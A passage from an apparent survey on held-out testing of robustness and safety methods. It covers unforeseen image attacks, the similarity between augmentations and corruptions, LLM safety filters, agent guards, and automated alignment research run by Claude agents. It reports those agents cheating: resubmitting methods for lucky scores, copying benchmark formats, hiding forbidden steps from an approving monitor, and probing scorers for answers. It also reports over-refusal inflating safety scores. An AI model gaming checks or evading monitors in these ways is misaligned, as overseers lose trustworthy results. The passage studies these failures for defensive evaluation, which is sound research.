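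Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice the computation of training on L2 alone and left the held-out score almost unchanged. Specialised defences score above 80 against their own attacks, so there was plenty of room for improvement. L2 training helped substantially against every test attack except Fog, a weakness that the average score does not show.

Some training methods that use no attacks improve robustness with less loss of accuracy on unaltered images. AugMix, which blends simple random distortions of the training images, raised one network's held-out score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its accuracy on unaltered images from 94.2% to 95.1%. L2 training improves robustness much more, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about ten points.

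Six attacks are a small sample for estimating performance on all the others, and they were not chosen at random. A later revision of the benchmark by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024) introduces eighteen new attacks, whereas the earlier version introduced four. This makes the average less dependent on any one attack, but the designers still choose which attacks represent the unforeseen ones. Real attackers also adapt to the defences they meet, so they find failures that any fixed set of attacks misses.

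### A bound on the gap between known and unknown attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask when robustness to a known attack guarantees anything about an unknown one. They describe an attacker by a threat model, a rule N that gives, for each input x, the set N(x) of altered inputs the attacker can produce. The learner trains against a source threat model S. The real attacker uses a target threat model T, which includes everything in S and more. The risk of a classifier f under a threat model N is its loss when the attacker always picks the worst option:

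L_N(f) = average over inputs x of [ largest loss of f on any x′ in N(x) ]

L_T(f) can't be smaller than L_S(f), because the real attacker has more options. To limit the difference, Dai and colleagues split the classifier into a part h that turns an input into a list of features and a final part that turns the features into a label. The variation of h measures how far an attacker can move the features:

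V(h, N) = average over x of [ largest distance between h(x₁) and h(x₂), for x₁ and x₂ in N(x) ]

Their bound is

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

where ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the classifier's output changes, and σ limits how fast that output can change as the features change. The reasoning is short. The unaltered input belongs to both threat models, so the extra loss under T is at most the loss the attacker can add to that input. The attacker can add loss only by moving the features, and the rest of the classifier can magnify that movement by at most ρ × σ.

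The learner cannot calculate V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that there is an expansion function s such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h the learner might choose. The function must be increasing and shrink to zero as the source variation does. If s exists, making the features steady under the known attack also limits how much the unknown attack can move them.

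This assumption can easily fail. Suppose an input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The known attacker can shift x₁ by up to 1 in either direction, while the real attacker can shift x₂ by the same amount. A learner that uses the single feature 10x₂ has a source variation of zero, since the known attack never changes x₂, but a target variation of 20. No expansion function can map zero to 20, so training against the known attack gives no guarantee against the unknown one. The missing feature in Meta-World's diversity condition causes the same kind of failure.

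Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for a restricted class of linear features when the source and target both cap the size of the change, as L2 and L∞ do. They have no such proof for neural networks. They measured both variations in 315 snapshots of a small image network and found that a straight line could bound one by the other in all four pairs of threat models they tried. This supports the assumption for those four pairs, but the check requires a known attack, so it can't confirm the assumption for unforeseen ones.

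The theory does suggest penalising variation under the known attack during training. The table shows accuracies, in per cent, for one network on the image dataset CIFAR-10. In the last column, the attacker may use whichever of several attacks works, including warping and recolouring.

| Known attack | Penalty | Unaltered images | Known attack | Any of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | No | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.3 |
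| L2 | Yes | 85.2 | 67.4 | 11.8 |
| L∞ | No | 82.8 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| L∞ | Yes | 72.9 | 48.8 | 12.6 |

Without the penalty, a classifier that gets two thirds of the images right under the known attack gets almost none right when the attacker has a wider choice. The penalty helps, but the classifier still fails on almost nine images in ten, and ordinary accuracy drops by 3 points for L2 and 10 for L∞. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose and may not predict the actual loss well.

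### Different names, similar distortions

Images also suffer accidental damage such as blur and noise. ImageNet-C tests classifiers on 15 such corruptions, each at five severities. A developer could score well simply by training on the same 15, so researchers remove them from their augmentations, the random distortions they apply to training images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this isn't enough to keep the test corruptions unseen. They trained classifiers with several augmentations, none of which was motion blur, and tested them on motion-blurred images. Colour augmentations didn't help, but geometric ones helped a great deal. The training procedure overlaid several shifted copies of an image, which looks much like motion blur.

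To measure such similarity, Mintun and colleagues need a way to place distortions on a map. They take a network trained without any of the augmentations under study, run images through it with and without a distortion, and record the average change in its last hidden layer. Two distortions are close if they change that layer in similar ways. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption, which they call the Minimal Sample Distance (MSD), is

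MSD = smallest distance between any sampled augmentation and the average position of the corruption

MSD uses the smallest distance because a network can learn from rare examples. Suppose a corruption lies at 10 on a one-dimensional map. One scheme always produces distortions at 6, while another produces them at 0 in 99% of cases and at 10 in 1%. The first scheme is closer on average, but its MSD is 4 and the second scheme's is 0. In an experiment that mixed two distortions in training, error on one of them stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero, as MSD predicts but average distance does not.

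Mintun and colleagues then trained classifiers with all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6, so classifiers usually did better on a corruption when their augmentations came closer to it. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary images that the map represents it badly.

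If similarity explains the gains, the gains should be smaller on corruptions that are less like the old ones. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C on their map. They adjusted the severities so that both sets would be about equally hard for a classifier with default training, and fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation performed. The table gives error rates in per cent, so lower is better.

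| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Gain over default, ImageNet-C | Gain over default, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default only | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on a new set of dissimilar corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its improvement and Patch Gaussian keeps only an eighth. Patch Gaussian adds noise to parts of an image, which prepares a classifier for noise but for little else. Every augmentation method tested had a higher error on the new set. Five other networks that don't depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent increase in error, so the new corruptions are probably not harder in general.

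Results on the new set also depend heavily on which corruptions it includes. Without two of its ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be almost level with default training, at 57.3% and 57.2% against 57.4%. Mintun and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat augmentations as a very small training set and corruptions as a very small test set, and keep a separate group of dissimilar corruptions for validation. The validation corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C are too similar to its test corruptions for this.

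### New prompts from the same list

Defences for language models raise the same question about similarity, but testers have split their data at different levels. Slater (2025) holds out individual prompts in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*. In this system, an input filter checks prompts against a growing list of rules, and GPT-4o judges each response before the user sees it. When the judge catches a harmful response, another model writes a new rule so that the input filter can block similar prompts.

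Slater ran the system on the first 260 prompts of AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, then froze the rules and ran the other 260. One prompt in each half got past both filters, an attack success rate of 0.38%. The 95% confidence interval for each rate runs from about 0.01% to 2.1%, so a difference of one percentage point or more between the halves could have gone undetected.

The absence of a gap is weak evidence about what the system learned, because GPT-4o was the same in both halves and caught most of what the rules missed. Slater acknowledges that the success rate would have stayed low without any rules. He also uses the judge to measure his results, so some harmful responses that it failed to recognise may not have been counted. The share of unseen prompts that the rules alone blocked, 178 of 260 (68.5%), is a better measure of transfer.

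That figure still comes from new prompts on a single list, AdvBench. In a related experiment, a rule that Slater's system wrote after a prompt about identity theft would also have caught a prompt on a quite different subject, because both contained a phrase about avoiding detection. Recurring phrases like this are shared structure, but they may be peculiar to AdvBench. All 520 prompts are also direct requests, so the test covers none of the three broad categories of disguised attack that Slater describes.

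The frozen rules wrongly blocked 6 of 260 harmless prompts (2.3%). Llama Guard 4, a ready-made safety classifier, blocked 43.1% of harmless prompts and let through 7.9% of AdvBench. The comparison somewhat favours Slater's system, because its 2.3% seems to cover only the rules and not the judge, which wrongly flagged 4% of harmless exchanges in a separate check. When the system could write only rules that match word patterns, they stopped 279 of the 520 harmful prompts and 5.0% of harmless ones. When it could write only rules that compare meanings, they stopped 36 harmful prompts and 0% of harmless ones.

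### New scenarios, familiar attacks

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) holds out whole scenarios. It protects a language-model agent with a guard, a separate model that judges whether an action is risky, and with a set of written rules, permissions and lessons. The system revises the written part after each task, using feedback on what went wrong, and retrains the guard less often. The main version adapts on the first 512 tasks of a stream of 1,024, and a second version retrains the guard on all 1,024. The final test uses 300 other tasks, with the guard and the written part frozen.

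Of the 300 test tasks, 200 concern security, where an attacker tries to turn the agent against its user. These come from four scenarios that are absent from both the stream and the validation tasks. The other 100 concern safety, where the agent may cause harm with no attacker involved. Cheng and colleagues split the safety tasks at random, so these 100 are in-distribution. An appendix describes all the test scenarios as unseen, which doesn't match the account of the split. The table gives percentages.

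| Protection | Security: unsafe outcomes | Security: tasks completed | Safety: unsafe outcomes | Safety: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 2.0 | 45.0 | 52.0 |
| Guard alone | 22.0 | 0.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 |
| Full system before adapting | 20.0 | 2.0 | 17.0 | 73.0 |
| Full system after adapting on 512 tasks | 0.0 | 88.0 | 23.0 | 68.0 |
| Full system, guard retrained on all 1,024 tasks | 0.0 | 85.0 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

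In unseen security scenarios, adaptation eliminated unsafe outcomes, and the agent still completed most of its tasks. On the safety tests, where the tasks were supposedly more familiar, unsafe outcomes rose from 17% to 23% after adaptation on 512 tasks, and retraining the guard on all 1,024 returned them to 17%. With 100 test tasks, a six-point difference could be chance, but neither version shows a benefit. During the stream, adaptation had reduced unsafe outcomes on safety tasks from 33.4% to 26.9%.

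The likely reason is that the security tasks share more structure. They all use the same mixed attack setting, so a lesson about handling it can apply in any scenario, whereas the ways an agent can cause accidental harm may have less in common. If so, changing the scenario is a milder test than it appears, because the defence still has to recognise much the same thing. For the main version, unsafe outcomes over all 300 tasks combined fell from 19.0% to 7.7%, but the entire improvement came from the security tasks.

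Completion rates serve here as a proxy for false refusals. The guard alone cut unsafe outcomes on security from 89.5% to 22%, but the agent then completed none of its tasks. The guard was not the only cause, since the agent completed only 2% without it. On ATBench, an outside collection of agent records, retraining the guard raised the share of unsafe records it recognised from 72.8% to 75.5%, but also raised its false alarms on safe ones from 10.4% to 11.7%.

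### Withholding a kind of attack

Neither language-model study trains a defence on some kinds of attack and tests it on a kind left out of training, the way ImageNet-UA does for images. Such a test would group attacks into families and hold out each family in turn, as Wei and colleagues did with clusters of language tasks.

SafeCoEvo's closest approximation to a test on unforeseen attacks uses tasks from two outside benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentHarm. On AgentDojo, the adapted system had no unsafe outcomes and completed 28.3% of tasks, exactly the same as the guard alone before any adaptation. On AgentHarm, adaptation raised accuracy from 45.3% to 48.2%. These percentages fit a set of 137 tasks, which would make the gain four tasks. Cheng and colleagues built both sets from tasks that a related model had failed, so the rates don't describe the benchmarks as a whole.

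Grouping attacks into families by name would repeat the mistake that Mintun and colleagues found. ImageNet-C lists glass blur among its blurs, but on their map it behaves more like noise, and training on patches of noise prepares a classifier for it. A tester who held out "blur" and trained on "noise" would therefore have trained on something very similar to one of the test corruptions. A measure like MSD could reveal such overlaps between attacks on language models before the test, if it compares attacks by their effects on a model rather than by their names.

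## Automated alignment research: safety benchmarks withheld from the system that designs the fix

In most of the earlier cases, people developed the method and decided which version to keep. In two studies from 2026, AI agents did this work. Researchers at Anthropic had the company's Claude models propose training methods, run them, read the scores and try again. Such agents can test well over a hundred methods in two days, so they optimise against a visible benchmark far more than a human team would. They may also break the rules to raise a score. Both are reasons to withhold some benchmarks from them.

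### Ten failures and a research loop

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), studied ten alignment failures, which are unwanted behaviours that a deployed model might plausibly show. They include deception (stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure), sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output). For each failure, the team picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters and a lot of room to improve. The results therefore show how well the agents repair a clear defect, but don't show how well they would improve a model that already behaves well.

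For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published methods. Five research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel and repeated the following loop:

1. The agent reads the survey and all the scores so far, then describes a new method in a short paper.
2. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, checks the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or text written by a larger model.
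3. The approved program trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents.

The loop ran for up to 48 hours or until scores stopped rising. The agents proposed between 151 and 221 methods for each of nine failures, and 44 for reward hacking.

The winning method against deception is typical in that it trains the target model on its own answers. It collects the model's answers to neutral questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, and trains the model to give the same answers when the prompt adds pressure. Other examples contain a false statement that the model must correct. Each is paired with a similar example containing a true statement, so that the model doesn't learn to contradict whatever it reads. Further examples train the model to keep following harmless formatting instructions.

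The agents saw scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure. Methods could not train on these benchmarks, but the agents used the scores to choose which methods to develop further, so the benchmarks served as validation tasks. One more benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from the agents throughout.

### A score that one benchmark can sink

For each visible benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculate how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closes:

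closed = (new score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.70 closes half the gap (0.30/0.60). The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product.

Suppose one method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, while another closes 0.5 on all three. The uneven method has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.6 to 0.5, but its geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0)^(1/3) = 0, while the even method's is 0.5. If the uneven method closed 0.01 of the gap on the third benchmark, its geometric mean would be only 0.20. An agent scored by the geometric mean therefore gains most by working on the benchmark where its method is weakest.

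The sycophancy results show this effect. The best method closed 67.7% of the gap on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but its overall score was only 26.4%, which implies that it closed about 8% on the third.

A method also has to pass a capability check, since a model could become safer by becoming less useful. The evaluator tests general knowledge with 300 questions, arithmetic with 200 problems and instruction-following with 200 prompts. It rejects a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lies entirely below the untrained model's.

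This check is lenient because it uses so few questions that the intervals are wide enough for a drop of about 11 points to pass. Instruction-following got worse under all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points under five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

### Same mechanism, different distribution

Chen and colleagues chose each withheld benchmark by two criteria. It must test the same mechanism of failure as the visible benchmarks, and its examples must come from a different distribution. They distinguish three ways in which the examples can differ:

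- **Scenario.** The withheld examples come from another part of the same benchmark. For power seeking, the agents saw scores from some of the text-adventure games in a collection called MACHIAVELLI, and the withheld test used other games from it.
- **Domain.** The withheld examples come from a different dataset. For hallucination, the visible benchmarks test whether a model's claims have support in a source document, and the withheld one, SummEdits, tests whether a summary is consistent with its source.
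- **Format.** The task takes a different form. For prompt injection, the withheld benchmark, InjecAgent, places the hidden instruction in the output of a tool that the model uses as an agent.

Two of the ten withheld benchmarks change the scenario, six change the domain, and two change both domain and format. None changes only the format, so the study cannot show which kind of change is hardest. For jailbreaks, where a user disguises a harmful request, the visible benchmarks cover three kinds of disguise and the withheld benchmark uses a fourth. This is close to the test that the previous section described as missing for language models, although it withholds only one family of attacks.

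The same-mechanism criterion makes a failure on a withheld benchmark easier to interpret. Suppose a fix for lying under pressure doesn't work on a benchmark where the user instructs the model to lie. The fix may be overfitted to the visible benchmarks, or the two kinds of lying may have different causes, in which case there was little reason to expect transfer. Using benchmarks that share a mechanism rules out the second explanation. Meta-World uses training tasks that resemble its test tasks for much the same reason.

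But the criterion also prevents the study from measuring something many users would want to know. Chen and colleagues give lying under pressure and lying on instruction as an example of two mechanisms, and they test only the first. Their deception result therefore doesn't show whether the fixed model would still lie when told to, though a company that deploys the model needs it to be honest in both cases.

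Someone also has to judge whether two benchmarks share a mechanism. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark. This can confirm that a benchmark elicits the intended behaviour, but not that the behaviour has the same cause across benchmarks. They also did not measure how different the withheld examples are from the visible ones, whereas Mintun and colleagues did measure such differences for image corruptions. For power seeking and privacy, the withheld examples come from benchmarks that also supplied visible ones, so the two sets may share a writing style or a scoring method as well as a mechanism.

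Designers could keep the criterion and add a second withheld benchmark, scored separately, for another mechanism. Poor performance on it would show users what the fix doesn't cover, but would not show that the fix had overfitted.

### Results on the withheld benchmarks

The table shows how much of the gap the best method closed on the visible benchmarks for each failure.

| Failure | Withheld benchmark | What changes | Gap closed on visible benchmarks |
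|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics | Domain | 96% |
| Deception | DeceptionBench | Domain | 82% |
| Prompt injection | InjecAgent | Domain and format | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | StrongREJECT | Domain | 67% |
| Social bias | Scenes with two people | Domain and format | 60% |
| Privacy violation | PrivaCI-Bench, questions on EU data law | Scenario | 57% |
| Power seeking | MACHIAVELLI, other games | Scenario | 41% |
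| Hallucination | SummEdits | Domain | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | SciQ, science questions | Domain | 39% |
| Sycophancy | SYCON-Bench | Domain | 26% |

For all ten failures, the method with the highest visible score also beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. If the methods had no effect on that benchmark and scores were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would improve by chance about one time in a thousand. This is good evidence that the agents' research process tends to produce fixes that carry over to another benchmark for the same mechanism.

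The evidence for each individual fix is weaker, because each had only one withheld benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop each idea. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, six human proposals against deception closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods closed 85%, averaged over several runs. These figures compare the average human proposal with the agents' best methods. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The safety researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck (see the ARC-AGI section). For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

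### From held-out benchmark to validation task

Chen and colleagues also wanted to test the fixes on larger models and in open-ended conversations. For each failure, they took the methods with the highest visible scores and carried forward the one that did best on the withheld benchmark. This made the withheld benchmark a validation task, so the chosen method's score on it is biased upwards. The bias is probably small, because they chose among only about three methods. The ten-out-of-ten result does not have this bias, because it uses whichever method had the highest visible score.

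They therefore needed another test that had not been used to choose the method, and used Petri, an open-source tool for auditing language models. An auditor model receives a short description of the failure, invents a new scenario to provoke it, and talks to the target model. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour anywhere in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. In the jailbreak audit, for example, a clear refusal scores 1 and concrete help with a harmful request scores 8 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as both auditor and judge.

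Chen and colleagues ran audits with one, three and five conversational turns. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and length of conversation. The researchers then applied the same training methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The improvements on the withheld benchmarks persisted, and the Petri results were similar. The benchmark results on larger models aren't fully independent, because the researchers had used the same benchmark to help choose the method, but the Petri results are.

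Petri's auditor generates its own scenarios, so a method cannot have been fitted to them in advance. But its instructions cover the same mechanism as the benchmarks, so a deception audit, like the benchmarks, doesn't check for lying when told to lie.

### How well visible scores predict the audit

For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods that ranked differently by visible score, using 100 three-turn conversations for each method. The table gives the average Petri scores, where lower is safer.

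| Model | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning methods closed similar shares of the gap on the visible benchmarks, 82% for deception and 79% for prompt injection. In the Petri audits, the prompt-injection fix lowered the score by 6.6 of a possible 7.7 points (86%), but the deception fix lowered it by 1.8 of 6.5 (28%). Someone with only the visible scores would have expected about equal success. Petri rates the worst moment of a conversation, so it may be a harsher test than a benchmark average, but this applies to both failures.

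Methods at the top of the ranking did little or no better in the audits than those in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the visible benchmarks may be unable to produce further generalisation, that the small models may already be close to the safest behaviour they can learn, or that audit results may keep improving, but too slowly to detect with four methods per failure. Near the bottom of the ranking, a method with a slightly positive visible score for deception left the model worse than it was without training.

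In another experiment, visible scores also did not match audit results. Chen and colleagues had a judge model reject any proposal that wasn't sufficiently novel. On sycophancy, the best method found under this rule closed 34% of the visible gap, compared with 23% for the best method found without it. But it did worse in the Petri audit and was only slightly safer than the untrained model. On power seeking, the two methods had equal visible scores, but the one found under the novelty rule did much better in the audit.

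### Optimising one benchmark instead of several

Chen and colleagues repeated the prompt-injection search with only one visible benchmark, Open Prompt Injection, to check whether using several mattered. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the other two benchmarks from the main run, it closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so it made the model worse on the second.

The same method nevertheless closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the withheld benchmark from the main study. If the researchers had checked only InjecAgent, they would have concluded that the method generalised well. One withheld benchmark is therefore little evidence that a single fix generalises, even when the benchmark differs in both domain and format.

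Chen and colleagues then ran a larger version on jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each optimised for one benchmark, and the researchers tested each team's winner on three benchmarks the team hadn't seen.

| Visible benchmark | Gap closed by the typical agent's best method | Average change on three unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% | Within 0.03 of zero |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% | Within 0.03 of zero |
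| StrongREJECT | 79.2% | Within 0.03 of zero |

The changes on unseen benchmarks are on a scale from 0 to 1. Each winner's results improved on one unseen benchmark and got worse on the other two.

Optimising one benchmark also rewarded models that refused more. This experiment included a check for false refusals. On HarmBench, the methods that failed the check closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model complied with 6% of harmless requests, while the check required 58%. Without the check, the agents' best-scoring methods would have included many that mainly taught the model to refuse.

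These results support optimising several benchmarks at once, much as adding clusters of training tasks helped FLAN. They don't show how many benchmarks are enough. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many as possible, because they found it hard to predict which single benchmark would lead to better generalisation.

### When the audit becomes the target

Petri works as a held-out test only if nobody optimises for its score. In three further runs, however, Chen and colleagues had the agents work to improve that score, partly because one audit can cover ten kinds of behaviour with fewer resources than 30 to 50 separate benchmarks would need.

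Two of these runs lasted a week each and used open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers scored each method by taking the geometric mean over the behaviours that improved and multiplying it by the fraction of the ten behaviours that did, because a plain geometric mean would be zero if any behaviour failed to improve. If eight of the ten improve and each closes half its gap, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%. The best accepted methods scored 21.6% on the smaller model and 38.7% on the larger.

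Methods could score higher if they refused more harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, one method scored 48.0%, more than twice the accepted winner's score, but it failed the researchers' check because it refused too many of these requests. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 involved this problem.

In the third run, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result closed 65% of the gap on the audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had tuned its data on this audit, so 65% is a validation score and could overstate how close the trained model is to the released one in other situations. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only the ten failures they measured,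 not alignment in general.

### Cheating by an automated developer

An automated developer may try to raise its score without improving the model. After the runs, a monitoring model read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. They confirmed cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Some attempts fell into more than one category:

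- In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".
- In ten, it built training data that copied a benchmark's format.
- In eight, it tried to hide a forbidden step from the monitor that approves proposals.

None of the 39 became a winning method. Only one reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

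The true number of attempts could be higher than 39, which counts only those the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The withheld data belonged to a separate user account, and operating system permissions stopped the agents' account from reading it, so its secrecy didn't depend on the agents' honesty. Agents submitted trained models, and the evaluator returned only overall scores on the visible benchmarks. According to an appendix, the agents' instructions mentioned that a withheld benchmark existed, although the main text says otherwise. Knowing about it may have encouraged the agents to look for more general methods, but it didn't tell them which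 benchmark to prepare for.

File permissions can't prevent all leakage. The withheld benchmarks are public, so Claude may have learned about them during pre-training. The agents could also search the web, and their literature survey was supposed to cover well-known benchmarks for each failure. An agent could therefore have designed a method to suit the withheld benchmark's style without opening the protected files. The code monitor would catch copied examples more easily than this kind of influence. The Petri audits are less exposed because their scenarios didn't exist until the audit began.

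### The earlier weak-to-strong study

Many of these precautions respond to problems in an earlier study. Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the different problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for humans supervising a future AI system more capable than they are.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

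PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

The agents developed their methods on one dataset, where the task is to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Although the test examples were separate from the training examples, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues say this essentially turned the test set into a validation set.

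The researchers then applied the agents' two best methods to mathematics and coding, which the agents hadn't used for development. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened coding performance. This method relied on the strong model's initial predictions, which were much less accurate for code. The researchers allowed themselves to retune each method's settings for the new datasets, so these scores show that the main idea transferred but not that an unchanged method would have done as well.

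Wen and colleagues adapted only one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical account its PGR in development was 0.78, well below the best. The method needed a clear preference signal from the untrained model, and that signal was too weak in the production data. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of extracting it might help.

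The August study doesn't settle whether fixes found on small models transfer to production models. It tested its fixes on models with up to 14 billion parameters, but for the larger open models and Claude Opus 4.8, the agents started a new search instead of reusing a fix.

The earlier agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing their prediction for one test example at a time and checking whether the score rose. The reusable holdout from the ARC-AGI section adds noise to prevent this kind of inference. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten over hundreds of hours of research. In the August study, agents had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, which made it much harder to change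 one answer at a time.

Other shortcuts came from the datasets. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the weak teacher and choose that answer. In coding, an agent could run the programs to see whether they worked. Such shortcuts also did well on the out-of-distribution test questions, which were harder or came from other sources, so the test didn't expose them, just as new CoinRun levels didn't expose an agent that always ran right. Wen and colleagues therefore recommended using several datasets during development and entirely new ones for testing. The August study followed both recommendations for most of its failures.

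### Limitations and outside criticism

Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that a benchmark or an automated audit can measure. They didn't test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers might do after safety training. Their capability check covers only knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, so a fix could harm other abilities unnoticed. Training took only 30 minutes per method. Some serious failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and experiments on those failures would be much slower. When a failure has no benchmark, agents have nothing to optimise, as the next section discusses.

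Bowkis and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), published three months before the August study. They argue that automated research will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, and that even correct results could add up to an overconfident safety assessment. Optimisation favours the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. AI systems may also make errors unlike human ones or produce arguments that people can't evaluate. Because AI systems share weights, data and training processes, their errors may be more correlated than those of separate human researchers.

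Chen and colleagues reply that their problem is safer to automate because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, determines whether a fix works. This reasonably answers the concern that reviewers may misjudge individual methods. But people still chose the benchmarks and decided which ones shared a mechanism, and language models graded some of them. The concern about correlated errors also applies to the study's design, because Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating, and conducted and judged the audits. A behaviour that all of these models classify as harmless could pass every stage. Audits by people or by another developer's model would be a useful check.

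In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, *automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter argues that withholding test data cannot correct a mistake in how researchers framed the problem. The commenter compares this to aircraft that flew into the ground while the autopilot followed its specification. The engineers had tested the automation against its specification, but it took specialists in human behaviour to identify how it confused pilots. The same-mechanism criterion has a similar weakness, because withholding more benchmarks for lying under pressure would never reveal that a model lies on instruction.

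The forum post *takes on automating alignment* discusses Anthropic's approach and makes a more practical proposal, which is to keep validation data where the model cannot reach it and to add honeypots (decoys that only a cheating agent would use). The August study kept its withheld benchmarks out of its agents' reach, but the agents still saw scores on their validation tasks. Honeypots could help with the uncertainty about the 39 detected cases. Researchers could plant a file of false test answers, record every agent that opened it, and check how many of those agents the monitor had also flagged. They could then estimate how much cheating of that kind the monitor misses.

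## Hazards that no developer listed: independent authors, real incidents and estimates of the unseen

Someone had to think of the tasks in every held-out test described so far. Langosco and colleagues, for example, could move CoinRun's coin only after noticing that it always stood in the same place. A safety intervention will also have to work in situations that nobody on the development team considered, so the team can't write tests for them.

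A household robot shouldn't hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, leave a blanket on a space heater, or mix bleach with ammonia when told to clean the kitchen. Each rule is obvious once stated, but in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to list every such rule.

Testers can partly account for hazards that no developer listed by asking an outsider to list hazards, testing on real incidents, or estimating how much their own tests have missed.

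### Hazards written by an outsider

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used an outside author to test a guard for robots. The hazards come from how ordinary objects are arranged. For instance, a robot told to clear a desk may pull out a book that supports something heavy. Each scenario has a safe layout, a trap layout, and a control layout in which the same objects stand in unusual but harmless positions. Without a guard, five robot policies caused the harmful outcome in 79% to 93% of traps and in at most 1.4% of controls, so an unusual scene alone did not cause the failures.

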